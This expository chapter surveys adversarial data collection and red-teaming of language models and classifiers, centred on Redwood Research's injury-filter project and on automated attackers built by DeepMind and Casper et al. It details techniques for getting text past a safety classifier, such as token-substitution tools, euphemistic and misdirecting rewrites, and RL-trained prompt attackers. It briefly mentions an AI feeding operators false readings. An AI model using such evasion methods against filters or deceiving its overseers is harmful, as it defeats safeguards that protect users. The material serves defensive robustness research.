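Writing inputs from scratch that fool a strong model can be very slow. In *Models in the Loop*, Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues (2021) measured how long it takes and tested whether software could help. Crowdworkers read a Wikipedia passage, wrote questions about it and marked the answers in the text. The target model was among the best question-answering models of the time, and other workers checked every question. When writers were not trying to fool a model, 0.63% of their questions were valid ones that the model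 got wrong, an average of more than three hours of writing per confirmed failure. When they could see the model's answers and earned a bonus for fooling it, the share rose to 1.86% and the time fell to 81 minutes.

The assistance came from a second model that drafted questions. A writer marked an answer, asked for a draft, and could then accept it, edit it or ask for another. What this achieved depended on which drafts writers saw first, as the researchers found when they added drafts to the version of the task without an opponent:

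| Drafts shown first | Median time per question | Questions that fooled the model | Time per confirmed failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No drafts | 57 seconds | 0.63% | 192 minutes |
| Those the drafting model rated most likely | 38 seconds | 0.62% | 145 minutes |
| Those the opponent was least sure about | 63 seconds | 2.77% | 50 minutes |
| Those the opponent answered worst | 56 seconds | 4.02% | 29 minutes |

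The most likely drafts made writing a third faster but did not raise the rate of failures. Drafts that the opponent had answered badly saved almost no time per question, but cut the time per confirmed failure by more than 80%. Many of these drafts were probably flawed, since a model will also "fail" a question that makes no sense. Writers had to turn the promising ones into fair questions. Redwood gave its writers a tool with a similar purpose, which suggested changes to a story.

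However, the model trained on the collection with the most failures per hour did worse on adversarial tests than one trained on questions people wrote against the opponent without help. The drafts came from a model trained only on ordinary questions, so they may have led writers towards a narrower set of failures than they would have found alone.

### Why writers repeat themselves

People who find a trick that works tend to keep using it. Some of Anthropic's workers reused a template that asked for an insulting term for X starting with the letter Y, changing X and Y each time. Ganguli and colleagues attributed this to how the workers were paid. Most earned a fixed amount for each set of five conversations, so they could earn more quickly by thinking less about each attack.

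The trained writers in the hate-speech project were paid by the hour but still used templates, such as a group's name followed by "are" and an insult. They said in discussions that templates helped them cover many different groups, which was a sensible aim, and raised the share of entries that fooled the model. A classifier easily learns to recognise a repeated template, so a thousand such entries may teach it little more than a few dozen would.

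In Adversarial NLI, the writers' favourite trick was to use numbers. Of the first-round errors that an expert examined, 38% depended on quantities, dates or ages. The share fell to 32% in the second round and fell again in the third, for which Nie and colleagues give both 10% and 17%. Writers moved on to wordplay and less obvious meanings, perhaps because the retrained models had become better with numbers. If so, running several rounds is a partial remedy for writers repeating the same trick, because retraining can make the trick stop working.

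Attacks that nobody tries are harder to notice. Anthropic's models were trained partly on computer code, but none of the 38,961 attacks asked for harmful code. The company's own staff also found a kind of attack missing from the dataset, which was to ask the assistant to play a malicious character. The crowd was large, but everyone in it had the same brief list of example topics and probably thought of the assistant mainly as something to talk to.

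Testing a model on inputs from people who wrote none of its training data can reveal narrow coverage. Vidgen and colleagues first split each writer's entries between training and testing, and their classifier scored well. Its performance dropped substantially when they held out some writers entirely. The gap was much smaller in Adversarial NLI, which drew its writers from an open crowd. The best model there scored 55.1% on the whole test set and 52.0% on the part by writers absent from training. This fits the idea that individual writers' habits affect the data more when the team is small, although the two projects differed in many other ways.

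Bansal and Weld (2018) explain in *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns* that if every error earns the same reward, the best strategy after finding one is to look for similar ones. They showed this with an algorithm that searched photographs of cats and dogs for a classifier's confident mistakes. Nearly all of its first five finds were striped tabby cats near a cage.

They propose rewarding a set of errors for how much of the data it helps to explain:

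U = Σₓ c(x) · max s(x, q),

where the sum runs over the examples *x* that the classifier has confidently put in the class where mistakes are costly, and *c(x)* is its confidence. The maximum is over the errors *q* found so far, and *s(x, q)* measures how similar *x* is to *q*. A sixth caged tabby adds almost nothing to *U*, because the first five already explain the pictures around it. An error in a part of the data where nobody has found one adds much more.

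Bansal and Weld designed this measure for an algorithm that selects existing examples, but a project could pay writers on the same principle. It would need some care where the aim is to prevent rare disasters, because an isolated error has few neighbours in ordinary data and so earns little. They regard this as an advantage of their measure, but for the story company, a single strange injury that the filter accepts may be what the writers should be looking for.

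### Ways to widen the search

The simplest remedies change the instructions. Vidgen and colleagues banned templates after the second round. Dinan and colleagues gave their workers a topic half the time, drawn from a list of 1,365 that included Gouda cheese and bowling. The usual insults are hard to apply to such topics. Ganguli and colleagues had workers describe their plan before each attack and keep to a single topic.

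More specific directions can produce more varied inputs, but also artificial ones. In its second round, the hate-speech project gave writers a list of 22 known classifier weaknesses to exploit, and some of their texts were unlike anything people post. The researchers then told writers to aim for realism, and in the third round asked them to find real hateful content and adapt it. In the fourth, they assigned each writer a target group and had them study forums where people attack that group. Ganguli and colleagues gave less specific directions to encourage creativity, and acknowledged that the right balance was unclear. They suggest combining free exploration with a list of known harms. A list alone would have left gaps, since reviewers who sorted a sample of the attacks into 20 categories often had to choose "Other".

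A project can also avoid artificial inputs by having people search for real ones, as Beat the Machine did. *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning* (Aroyo and Paritosh, 2021) describes a public contest at Google in which participants searched a large collection of existing photographs. Participants earned points when human raters disagreed with the average prediction of several models, which made the quirks of any one model less useful for scoring. This kind of search can find only the failures that the collection contains.

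Another approach gives writers ideas by showing them short rules that approximate when the classifier is confident. In *Contradict the Machine* (Vandenhof and Law, 2019), software derives these rules. For film reviews, a rule might be that a text containing "best" but not "bad" is positive. The worker sees a review that fits the rule and reports it as an error if it is actually negative. Otherwise, the worker has to rewrite it so that it becomes negative but still fits the rule, perhaps as "The best part was the closing credits." An algorithm chooses which rule to show next, based on how often each has led to errors.

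Vandenhof and Law tested their method on film reviews, food reviews and text messages. They counted the errors found and subtracted the cost of the workers' actions. On this measure, their method beat the clustering search of Lakkaraju and colleagues by 67.5%, 32.1% and 68.5%. Some of that advantage comes from letting people create examples, which the older method cannot do. Compared with asking workers to edit freely, the rules greatly improved results on the food reviews and text messages. They did not help with the film reviews, where they described the classifier's confident predictions poorly. Choosing the rules at random worked about as well as using the algorithm.

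The experiment suited the method. It used simple classifiers that looked only at which words a text contained, so rules about single words could describe them fairly well. The researchers had also removed a group of related examples from the training data to make sure there were errors to find. A large language model that judges a whole story is much harder to summarise in short rules, and a rule that describes it badly would not help writers much.

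## The Redwood project to eliminate injuries from generated stories

The people who attacked Redwood Research's classifier had no such rules and had to learn its weaknesses by trial and error. The team completed every stage of the cycle, from labelling ordinary stories to attacking the finished filter, and then published a frank account of how far the project had fallen short.

### The task

The system received three sentences of fan fiction and had to add a fourth that did not introduce a new injury. GPT-Neo, a language model with 2.7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), wrote the new sentence, and a classifier with 304 million parameters scored it. If the score was above a threshold, GPT-Neo tried again. After 100 rejected attempts, the system stopped and produced nothing. Ziegler and colleagues call the three given sentences the *prompt*, the new one the *completion*,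 and the two together a *snippet*.

Redwood trained the generator further on stories from fanfiction.net. By mistake, it used only the beginning of an archive sorted by file name, which contained many stories about Alex Rider, a teenage spy. Ziegler told Filan that the team left the mistake in place because all its data so far came from this generator. He thought the mistake might have made tests on ordinary text cover mainly the injuries found in spy stories. It might also have weakened the generator, which would set a lower standard of writing for the filtered system to match.

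A completion counted as injurious if, on the most natural reading, it introduced a new injury to a living person or animal, or revealed that an injury in the prompt was worse than the prompt had suggested. The injury had to begin before the completion ended and be at least as serious as a bruise or a cut. Illness and death also counted. The definition was broad enough to include a character mentioning in passing that an old friend had died, even if the death happened years before the story.

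Redwood sent everyone working on the task a document with further rulings and examples. Surge AI, a data-labelling company that supplied some of the contractors, describes the kinds of questions Redwood had to settle, such as whether a slap on the arm is bad enough to count or whether a zombie is a living person.

### Labelling the snippets

More than 100 people labelled snippets, but 25 of them produced over 95% of the labels. Labellers answered Yes, No or Unsure when asked whether the completion contained an injury. They did not know where a snippet came from, so they could not judge adversarial ones by a different standard. Redwood required each new labeller to match its staff's answers on ten snippets, and staff checked a sample of the later work.

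Most training snippets (89%) had only one labeller. When a snippet had several, the team used a staff member's label if there was one and otherwise the most common answer, breaking ties in favour of the more injurious one. In training, the team treated every Unsure as an injury to make the classifier cautious. For the test data, two people labelled each snippet and a third settled any disagreement. The first two disagreed on 0.39% of ordinary snippets and 10.2% of adversarial ones, so the adversarial snippets were much harder to judge.

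The first training set consisted of 166,210 snippets. Injuries are uncommon in randomly chosen fan fiction, so the team wrote rules to find passages where one was likely. One rule selected passages that contained "sliced" and a weapon such as "sword", but no food words such as "bread". The team then replaced the story's own next sentence with one from the generator and had people label the result. The labelers judged 10% of these snippets injurious. The classifier trained on this set alone is the *baseline* with which the team compared later classifiers.

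### Three ways of producing failures

In the first attack, contractors wrote snippets by hand in a web page that showed the classifier's score. They could submit a snippet if they believed it was injurious and it scored below 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. Partway through, the team replaced the baseline classifier with one trained on some of the snippets collected so far, so that writers would have to vary their methods. The attack produced 1,492 training snippets. Labellers judged 46% of them injurious, so they evidently often disagreed with the writers, who were supposed to submit only injuries.

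The second attack used the writers' handwritten snippets to generate more examples. The team had GPT-3, a large language model from OpenAI, paraphrase the snippets, changing names and details but keeping any injury in the last sentence. Checking a paraphrase takes a person much less time than inventing a new snippet. The team discarded every paraphrase that the classifier already rejected, and kept going until it had between five and ten accepted ones for each original. Labellers judged only 21% of the 12,514 paraphrases injurious, probably in part because of this selection. A paraphrase that turns a stabbing into a near miss is harmless, so the classifier accepts it and the team keeps it along with the real failures.

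For the third attack, contractors started from an existing injurious snippet and rewrote it until the score dropped below 0.05, while keeping the injury. Two tools helped them:

- **Token substitution.** A *token* is a word or part of a word. When a writer clicked on one, a second language model suggested replacements that fit the surrounding text. The page listed them in order of how far each would lower the classifier's score. Clicking between two tokens brought up suggestions for a word to insert.
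- **Saliency.** The page highlighted in yellow the tokens that were likely to affect the score most.

The saliency of token *i* is

‖∂f/∂eᵢ‖,

where *f* is the classifier's output and *eᵢ* is the list of numbers that represents the token inside the model. A large value means that a slight change to those numbers would move the score a lot. Replacing a word changes its numbers by more than a slight amount, so saliency is only a rough guide to which words are worth trying. The substitution menu is more exact, since it uses the score of each altered text. Neither tool can tell whether the text still describes an injury, which is why a person had to choose.

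| Training data | Snippets | Judged injurious | Approximate number of injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary stories, chosen for likely injuries | 166,210 | 10% | 16,600 |
| Written by hand | 1,492 | 46% | 690 |
| GPT-3 paraphrases | 12,514 | 21% | 2,600 |
| Rewrites made with the tools | 4,904 | 62% | 3,000 |

The three attacks together produced 18,910 labelled snippets, about 6,300 of which contained injuries. The team also tried training a language model to write adversarial snippets, without success.

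Filan asked whether starting from violent passages might keep the rewrites too close to what the team already had. Ziegler agreed that the contractors probably weren't exploring the full range of possible rewrites, and said they relied on a handful of strategies. He also saw an advantage in rewriting ordinary snippets, because the results stay closer to the text the filter would process in use.

Writers could submit completions that the generator would never have written. Ziegler told Filan that ruling these out would have been one more confusing constraint on the writers, and that more data seemed better than less. He was also thinking of a future generator that might try to get something past its filter. A filter tested only on such a generator's usual output offers little protection if the generator can change what it writes.

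### One rewrite, from 0.67 to 0.002

Ziegler and colleagues include a log of one attack on the classifier trained with the handwritten snippets. The log starts at 3:27 pm with a man who looks through his binoculars and thinks he sees a survivor in the rubble. In the completion, he says he had expected to search through more than a hundred bodies in that building alone. The classifier scored this at 0.67.

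By 3:35 the writer had used the tool's suggestions to turn the binoculars into a rifle, among other changes, and the score was 0.27. Seven minutes later the rubble had become overgrowth and the score was 0.066. The writer then added a clause by hand about how finding a single survivor would make the search worthwhile, which raised the score to 0.11. More suggestions lowered it to 0.0059. A second handwritten ending raised it to 0.072, and further suggestions lowered it to 0.0034. After two more edits, the writer submitted the snippet at 3:50 with a score of 0.002.

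The writer spent 23 minutes on this, much of it going back and forth with the tool. The tool's suggestions lowered the score but damaged the sense, and repairing the sense tended to raise the score again. In the final version, the man expects to go "tearing around like a hundred mummified rotting bodies". The sentence still mentions bodies, but the added "like" lets a reader take them as a comparison. The classifier missed something, though a careful person might also be unsure about it.

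Surge AI found that the best contractors had a background in creative writing, understood something about machine learning, and were patient. Their first ideas, such as euphemisms and double negatives, all failed. Two approaches that worked were poetic description ("wine-colored wetness" for blood) and what the company calls logical misdirection. In an example of the second, a character must press a button in time to stop a crate from crushing her legs, and the text then mentions only that time ran out.

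### A very strict threshold

With the classifiers trained, the team had to decide how low it could set the threshold without spoiling the stories. Contractors compared pairs of unfiltered completions of the same prompt and chose the better one or called a tie. From these choices the team could estimate, for any threshold, how well the completions that got through would do against unfiltered ones:

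Q = share of comparisons won + ½ × share tied.

A *Q* of 50% means that filtering does not reduce quality. The team chose the lowest threshold at which the 95% confidence interval for *Q* stayed above 48%. It then checked the result by having people compare filtered and unfiltered completions for 5,000 new prompts.

The classifier's thresholds were about 0.002, and it rejected anything that scored higher. To test it on ordinary text, the team labelled 100,033 new random snippets and found injuries in 2,447 of them.

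| Classifier | Threshold | Injuries missed, of 2,447 | Harmless snippets rejected | Quality (*Q*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.174% | 2 | 25.5% | 49.3% |
| With handwritten snippets added | 0.208% | 3 | 27.0% | 49.6% |
| With paraphrases added | 0.174% | 2 | 27.8% | 49.2% |
| With rewrites added | 0.18% | 2 | 24.5% | 49.4% |

Each row adds to the training data of the row above it. The team removed as many ordinary snippets as it added each time, so all four classifiers learned from 166,210 examples and the comparison reflects the kind of data rather than the amount.

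The filter rejects a quarter of harmless text, and in use it rejected between 50% and 60% of the completions that the generator proposed. Prompts in the middle of a fight account for a large share of the rejections, because each may need dozens of attempts. Readers hardly noticed the filtering, because a story can continue in many equally good ways. Ziegler told Filan that he would expect a greater loss of quality on tasks with less freedom. *Q* is also an average over random prompts, most of which are nowhere near an injury, so the few that the filter handles badly have little effect on it.

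For each classifier, there were some prompts to which the system could not add any acceptable sentence, and the team counted these as losses. Several of these prompts stopped in the middle of describing a death or an electrocution, where an injury is almost unavoidable. Others included a paintball hitting someone, the recipe for a magic potion, and an encyclopaedia-like passage about eye colour.

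The baseline classifier, which was trained without any adversarial snippets, missed two injuries in 2,447. Filtering reduced injuries from about 2.4% of completions to a few in 100,000 (by a weighted estimate), and nearly all of that reduction came from ordinary labelled data and a strict threshold. Any further improvement from adversarial training would have been hard to detect, because a classifier that missed nothing would have performed almost the same as one that missed two. At looser thresholds, where there were more misses to compare, the team still saw no meaningful difference between the four classifiers.

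The missed injuries were also very indirect. Between them, the four classifiers missed four different snippets, only one of which the researchers considered clearly injurious. In that snippet, a character reflects that she won't die forgotten, "Not like Alex." Only the last classifier rejected it. All four accepted a remark about remembering a past life, which implies that someone once died. The last classifier also accepted a greeting to a man who "didn't look so good" when the speaker last saw him, which could mean he had been hurt or drunk.

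### How long it took to break the classifier

The random test could not separate the classifiers, so the clearest measure of progress was how long people needed to find a failure. Contractors attacked all four classifiers with the rewriting tools over 14 days. Each day, the team randomly assigned each contractor a classifier without telling them which one. To succeed, contractors had to score below the real threshold of about 0.2%, which the page rescaled so that it still looked like 5%. Two other people labelled each submission, and a third decided if they disagreed. For each classifier, the team divided the total time contractors spent by the number of confirmed failures. A smaller experiment compared attacks with and without the tools.

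| Average time per confirmed failure | Baseline | Classifier trained on all three attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Without the tools | 20 minutes (16 to 24) | 44 minutes (31 to 67) |
| With the tools | 13 minutes (12 to 14) | 26 minutes (24 to 29) |

The figures in brackets are 95% confidence intervals. Adversarial training doubled contractors' time with the tools and increased it by a factor of 2.2 without them, though the second factor could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 3.5. The increase without the tools suggests that the classifier had learned more than how to resist the substitution menu. The tools saved contractors between a third and two-fifths of their time, and contractors said that working without them was much more frustrating.

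Ziegler and colleagues also tried each set of successful attacks on the other classifiers. Later classifiers caught most of the snippets that had fooled earlier ones, while snippets written to fool the last classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier ones. So training had created few of the remaining failures.

The successful snippets also seemed to become milder. One researcher rated ten snippets per classifier on a scale from 1 (no injury) to 10 (a specific injury of the greatest severity), without knowing which classifier each had fooled. In the worst one that fooled the baseline, a character learns that the hand he was told to look at is his only one. The worst one that fooled the last classifier is set in the afterlife, where a woman sees her father smiling at her, which implies that he has died too. One person's ratings of ten snippets per classifier are weak evidence, and the contractors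 had no particular reason to look for severe injuries.

A labelling mistake makes these results harder to interpret. Because of a misunderstanding with the labelling company, people labelling the ordinary test data could not answer Unsure, and the team then removed that option for the test attacks to keep the two consistent. Many borderline snippets therefore counted as injuries by default. This may partly explain why labellers judged 84% of the rewrites in the test set injurious, compared with 62% in the training set. The missing option also means that the break times measure how long it took to find something two people would call an injury if they had to choose, rather than how long it took to find an egregious failure.

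### Habryka's objection

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, asked whether the method had worked at all. He had always thought a large drop in failures on random text was likely, but he cared about the effort needed to construct a failure, which had only doubled. He had hoped for an increase of many orders of magnitude, enough that people could not find a failure without tools and would find it very hard even with them. Several doublings could eventually give real safety, but he suspected that the first was much easier to achieve than the later ones would be.

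Ziegler replied that the team had made real progress on defence but that he too had hoped for more. He thought the classifier was robust by the standards of machine learning, where most models are very easy to break. He guessed that a person without tools would need at least several hours to find a clear-cut failure, though nobody had tried this on the final classifier. He also thought the project had made more progress on attack than on defence. He estimated that the substitution tool sped up attacks about tenfold, but the team measured a speed-up of less than twofold on the contractors' failures, which were mostly borderline.

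To explain the small gain, Ziegler pointed out that 4,900 rewrites are few for a classifier of that size to learn from. A larger model should learn more from each one. It would also cost more to build, so spending heavily on adversarial examples would add proportionally less to the total cost. This is a reasonable hope, but the project produced only one doubling, which is not enough to show whether later doublings would cost the same.

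### The reassessment

In September 2022, Redwood published *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* by dmz (2022), Ziegler's username on LessWrong. According to the post, the project "fell well short" of its goal. Random sampling still found failures, and adversarial training had neither made them rarer nor eliminated egregious ones. The team now considered the tone of its first announcement too positive, regretted the misleading impression, and added a note to the announcement.

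The most striking new evidence was a snippet that Nate Thomas, one of the researchers, made with the rewriting tools in about 40 minutes. It begins with a couple talking quietly about light, flowers and walking in the garden. In the completion, the man's eyes explode and he dies instantly, "though not before" blurting out a list of patrol vehicles and nighttime spying. Although the injury is unambiguous, the classifier scored the snippet at 0.10%, below the strict threshold.

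Ziegler and colleagues give a very similar example that took a researcher about an hour to produce. The garden scene is nearly the same, the man's heart explodes, and he dies recommending camouflaged ships. In a version in Astral Codex Ten's *Can This AI Save Teenage Spy Alex Rider From A Terrible Fate?*, a brick kills him and his last vows turn into an advertisement for early tickets. All three examples surround a plain statement of death with a lot of calm or irrelevant text. Contractors had spent weeks on the same classifiers with the same tools, and their submissions were mostly indirect. The researchers were looking for something else and used different methods.

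The team also checked how well the classifier had learned from the rewrites. With the threshold at 0.5 instead of 0.002, it classified more than 99% of the held-out rewrites as harmless. Most of the rewrites contained injuries, though the sources differ on the share. dmz gives 79% for the training set, while the paper gives 62%. By either figure, a classifier that had learned to recognise these injuries would have scored most of the rewrites above 0.5.

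At the strict threshold, the same classifier rejected nearly all the held-out injuries of this kind, so its scores for them must have been mostly between 0.002 and 0.5. Many may have been in that range from the start, because writers collecting the training data only had to get the score below 0.05. A rewrite that scored 0.03 counted as a successful attack, even though the finished filter would have rejected it without any further training.

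### Why the training fell short

In dmz's account, four choices help to explain the result. He calls these explanations informed speculation, and the team did not test them separately.

The contractors' instructions were one problem. The team had asked them to push the score as low as they could while keeping the snippet injurious, so they wrote snippets near the edge of the definition. In a typical example, a woman says that someone made it look easy yesterday, and the reader has to work out that "it" was slitting a throat. Thousands of snippets like this teach a classifier to recognize hints and implications, but may do little to help it catch exploding eyes. dmz wasn't surprised that egregious failures remained when the training data contained none like them. He would have told contractors to make the injuries as severe and obvious as possible, and improved the tools to help with that.

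Redwood's broad definition of injury made this worse. Ziegler told Filan that he would have preferred a narrow definition for the failures that mattered and a wider one for training. A classifier that had learned to reject anything resembling an injury would then have had some margin before it accepted a real one. Redwood used something like the wider definition for training but also tested the classifier against it, so the tests counted failures on remarks that few people would mind seeing in a story.

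The team also updated the classifier only once while collecting rewrites. Many contractors kept reusing a tactic that worked, as writers in other projects had, and more frequent updates would have forced them to find new tactics.

This might also have dealt with a subtler problem. Text rewritten word by word from a menu tends to be recognisably strange, as the mummified bodies were. A classifier can learn to flag that strangeness without getting better at detecting injuries, and dmz suspected that this accounted for much of the measured improvement. It would explain why later classifiers caught the attacks on earlier ones, and why they gave the rewrites raised scores but not high ones. It explains less well why contractors without the tools also took longer to break later classifiers, although they may have been writing in a similar style by then. If training had continued, strange snippets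 would have stopped getting through. Contractors would then have had to write failures that looked like ordinary fiction, which the classifier could have caught only by recognising the injury.

The third cause was the classifier's small size, which kept it from learning much from about 6,000 adversarial examples. Ziegler and colleagues expected larger models to perform substantially better, but they thought researchers would still be in much the same position, since even the best models of 2022 missed many things that people understand.

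A comment under dmz's post offers some support for this. Quintin Pope gave the exploding-eyes snippet to GPT-3, a far larger model than Redwood's classifier. GPT-3 answered wrongly when asked directly whether the text contained violence or injury, but found the injury when Pope had it go through the text one step at a time. Thomas replied that a different model's success was unsurprising, because he had built the snippet to fool Redwood's classifier. The relevant test is how easily someone using the same tools could find a failure in the new model. Pope pointed out that the snippet had fooled GPT-3 too, until it reasoned step by step. But nobody had attacked the step-by-step version, so his experiment does not show how robust that version was.

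The first three causes interact. If the classifier was too small to learn from the rewrites it had, more rounds of work from contractors might have achieved little without a larger model. A larger model trained on the same borderline snippets might have become very good at detecting hints of injury and still accepted text about exploding eyes.

The fourth cause is the task itself. The classifier could let an injury through because it had not understood the text. Such a failure is weak evidence about whether a system will do what its makers want, since a model that was, in dmz's words, "genuinely 'trying its best'" could make the same mistake. The team worries most about catastrophes that require skill, such as a system breaking into the data centre where it runs and feeding its operators false readings. A system capable of doing that should also be capable of learning not to. The team would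 have learned little about these catastrophic failures from many of the changes that would have improved Redwood's numbers, such as using a larger classifier.

To bring the task closer to it, dmz suggests counting only injuries that the completion describes vividly, and training the generator itself to avoid them instead of using a separate classifier. A very weak generator would then almost never fail, because it could write a vivid injury only by accident. A stronger generator that could write them would have to know something about how such descriptions work, so it could presumably learn to avoid them. He adds that it remains to be seen whether this works in practice.

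This last point is about what the project could teach researchers who study advanced AI. The company that wants no injuries in its stories doesn't care whether the filter failed to understand a sentence or understood it and accepted it anyway, because its readers see the same story either way. It would welcome the improvement from a larger model.

### Why this was not a clean negative result

The results were disappointing, but poor choices in how the team carried out the training could explain them, so the team did not conclude that adversarial training fails. Showing that the method itself is inadequate would require training a sufficiently large model on egregious failures, updating it often, and finding that people could still break it easily, none of which Redwood did. In dmz's view, the project is evidence against expecting to achieve robustness easily "while making lots of mistakes",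 but it is only weak evidence about what better execution on a more manageable task could achieve.

That defence is fair, but people could defend almost any failed experiment in the same way. The explanations came after the results, and each could have been wrong. The project would have supported the method more strongly if even one of the suggested changes had clearly improved results in a follow-up.

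Readers disagreed about the tone of the reassessment. Nathan Helm-Burger thought it might now be too negative, since an unfinished task is not necessarily a failed one. Habryka, reviewing the post later, praised the team for admitting that it had overstated its results and thought the project had been reasonable to attempt.

Another reader, Rubi Hudson, asked why the team was stopping when it had a list of things to fix. The answer was that redefining the task and training a generator would mean starting almost from scratch, and that the team would learn faster from simpler tasks. The team moved to failures that a program can recognise, despite the risk, which Ziegler had raised with Filan, of coming to depend on such programs. This let it test, without waiting for contractors, whether training on weak attacks protects against strong ones and how often a model needs updating.

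## Having models write the inputs

A writer with Redwood's tools needed at least 13 minutes, on average, to find each confirmed failure. A language model can write thousands of candidates in that time. But if people have to read every candidate to identify the real failures, much of the time saved is lost.

The value of a generated example depends heavily on where its label came from. Ziegler explained to Filan why Redwood could not simply have another model do the labelling. If another model could tell whether a rewritten story still described an injury, the team should have used that model as its classifier. *Explore, Establish, Exploit* (Casper, Lin and colleagues, 2023) makes a similar point about automated red-teaming in general. If developers can already recognise a failure easily, they can filter it out of the training data or the outputs, and searching for more examples adds little.

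### From a single prompt to a trained attacker

In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), Perez, Huang and colleagues, mostly at DeepMind, tested how well a model could find failures without human writers. Their target was a chatbot built on Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. Gopher also wrote the questions, the chatbot answered them, and a smaller classifier judged whether each answer was offensive. The researchers had trained the classifier on existing conversations in which paid people tried to provoke chatbots. That training data was the only source of human judgement in the labels.

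The simplest method was to prompt the attacker with the start of a numbered list of questions to ask someone. The attacker produced 500,000 different questions, and the classifier flagged 18,444 of the chatbot's answers (3.7%) as offensive.

None of these is a confirmed failure in the sense used here, because no group of people checked them. If the classifier wrongly flagged 1% of inoffensive answers, nearly 5,000 of the 18,444 would be false alarms. Perez and colleagues accept that a classifier with many false alarms should only pick out candidates for other classifiers or people to check. Offensive answers that the classifier misses are a worse problem, because nobody gets to check them. Lowering the threshold catches some of them but also produces more false alarms.

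Once a project has some examples of failures, a model can write variations on them, as GPT-3 did when it paraphrased Redwood's handwritten snippets. Most of those paraphrases were harmless, so adding them to the training data with the original labels would have mislabeled most of them.

Perez and colleagues reused their failures in two other ways. In the first, they put five earlier questions into the prompt as examples and had the attacker continue the list. They favoured questions that had worked, choosing each with a probability proportional to

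e^(r/T),

where *r* is the classifier's score for the chatbot's answer, from 0 to 1, and *T* is 0.1. A question whose answer scored 1 was therefore about 22,000 times as likely to appear as one whose answer scored 0. This raised the share of offensive answers and left the questions about as varied as before. In the second, they trained the attacker further on the questions that had succeeded. That produced a similar share of offensive answers, but the questions were less varied.

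The strongest method was reinforcement learning, in which the attacker earned a reward of −log(1 − *r*) for each question. The reward rises steeply as the classifier becomes certain that the answer is offensive. An attacker trained only on this reward tends to settle on one question and repeat it, so the researchers added a penalty for moving away from the model they started with:

loss = α × (distance from the starting model) + (1 − α) × (loss for earning too little reward).

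With α at 0.3, the lowest value tested, over 40% of the chatbot's answers counted as offensive. But 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible", because the attacker had learned to ask what someone would do if they were invisible, which often drew an offensive answer. The human writers in earlier projects had also reused their favourite tricks. With α at 0.4, the questions were about as varied and as likely to provoke an offensive answer as those that paid people had written for the earlier dataset.

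The same classifier supplied the reward and measured the result, so some of the rise from 3.7% to over 40% could come from answers that the classifier wrongly flagged as offensive. Human labels on a random sample of a few hundred flagged answers would show how much.

Models and people also found different kinds of failures. Of the questions people wrote, 36% were themselves offensive, compared with 2.3% of those from the simple prompt and at most 19% of those from reinforcement learning. Innocent questions that get offensive answers are arguably more important for a company to find, since ordinary users are likely to ask them. Perez and colleagues concluded that searches by models and by people complement each other.

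They also warn that the attacker inherits the biases of its training data and will write few questions on some subjects. They generated hundreds of thousands of questions partly to compensate. They advise examining small groups of failures as well as large ones, because a failure that appears only a few times among the generated questions may be more common in real use.

### When no classifier exists yet

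Perez and colleagues could start with a classifier because a labelled dataset of offensive conversations already existed. But a team often has only a general idea of what it wants to prevent. Casper and colleagues designed a procedure for this situation and tried it on false statements by a version of GPT-3.

To collect a varied sample of the model's writing, the researchers first prompted it for interesting facts, removed text that did not look like a factual claim, grouped the rest by similarity and drew evenly from the groups. This left 20,000 statements. Two people then labelled each one as true by common knowledge, false by common knowledge, or neither. The researchers added the third label after looking at the sample, which contained many opinions, vague remarks and obscure claims. "Rainforests are amazing places", for example, fits neither of the first two labels.

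The two labellers agreed on 60.5% of the statements. In 27.7%, only one chose "neither", and in 11.7% one said true and the other false. The team trained five classifiers on these labels and combined them. It then used reinforcement learning to train a smaller language model to write prompts that led GPT-3 to make statements the combined classifiers labelled false. This smaller model received an extra reward when the prompts in a batch differed from one another.

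The classifiers judged 30% of the original sample to be false, compared with 74% of the statements that followed the attacker's prompts. Most of the new statements were about American politics, with frequent mentions of Republicans, Democrats, Obama and Russia. Very few of the labelled statements were about politics, so the researchers think the classifiers had learned something general about falsehood.

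I find the comparisons more convincing than the 74%. That figure comes from the classifiers, which recognised only 44% of the false statements in a held-out sample. Many of the paper's examples are also garbled fragments that are hard to call true or false. The researchers argue that accuracy matters less than whether the classifiers reward the attacker for the right thing, and they tested this by changing the source of the labels.

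Classifiers trained instead on an existing dataset of true and false claims made the attack look even more successful, labeling 95% of the resulting statements false. But the statements had no apparent tendency to be false, and many were toxic or violent text that made no factual claim. The existing dataset had no "neither" label, so its classifiers were not trained to handle such text, and the attack exploited this.

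The team also had ChatGPT label the 20,000 statements with the same three choices. ChatGPT labelled as false only about a quarter of the statements that people had labelled false. Classifiers trained on its labels were also easy to exploit, and the attack again produced statements with no apparent tendency to be false. Adding the third label was therefore not enough without human labellers. These experiments used a ChatGPT model from 2023. A current model would probably label common knowledge better, but an attacker could still find whatever it gets wrong.

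The reward for variety was essential. Without it, 61 of 100 sampled prompts were identical. In a second experiment, which aimed to provoke toxic text from GPT-2, the attacker without this reward wrote little except "would" and "you" and provoked no toxic text. With the reward, the share of toxic text rose from under 1% to an average of 31%. The researchers used a ready-made toxicity classifier in that experiment instead of human labellers.

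### What an attacker can know that the classifier does not

In these experiments the attacker tried to make a text generator fail, and a separate classifier could judge whether it had. Redwood wanted texts on which the classifier itself failed, so the classifier could not also be the judge. Ziegler and colleagues also doubted that a trained attacker would work because they could not rely on a language model to judge texts better than their best classifier. If a model could, they write, there would be some way to extract that ability, and the result would be their new best classifier.

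The argument is easiest to follow when the attacker and the classifier start from the same pretrained model:

1. To write missed injuries reliably, the attacker has to be able to tell which of its texts describe an injury.
2. The classifier began with the same knowledge, so with equivalent training data it could have learned to tell as well.
3. It would then reject those texts, and they would not be failures.

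Filan told Ziegler that he did not follow this reasoning, because training an attacker also means having people label what it writes, which adds information the original classifier never had. Ziegler conceded that the claim was "a little bit overstated". He agreed that an attacker could be a good way to explore, since it can propose texts that the classifier is likely to get wrong and that would be most useful for people to label. But he still thought that an attacker starting from roughly the same knowledge as the classifier should not be able to produce failures reliably without much new data.

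Filan suggested that new information could also come from noticing that a pattern inside the model is a sign of danger that the model does not express in its answers. Ziegler replied that ordinary training might already be able to use that information by adjusting the same part of the model. An attacker would gain an advantage only by finding an improvement that small adjustments cannot reach, or by comparing the model's computation with some broader understanding of the task.

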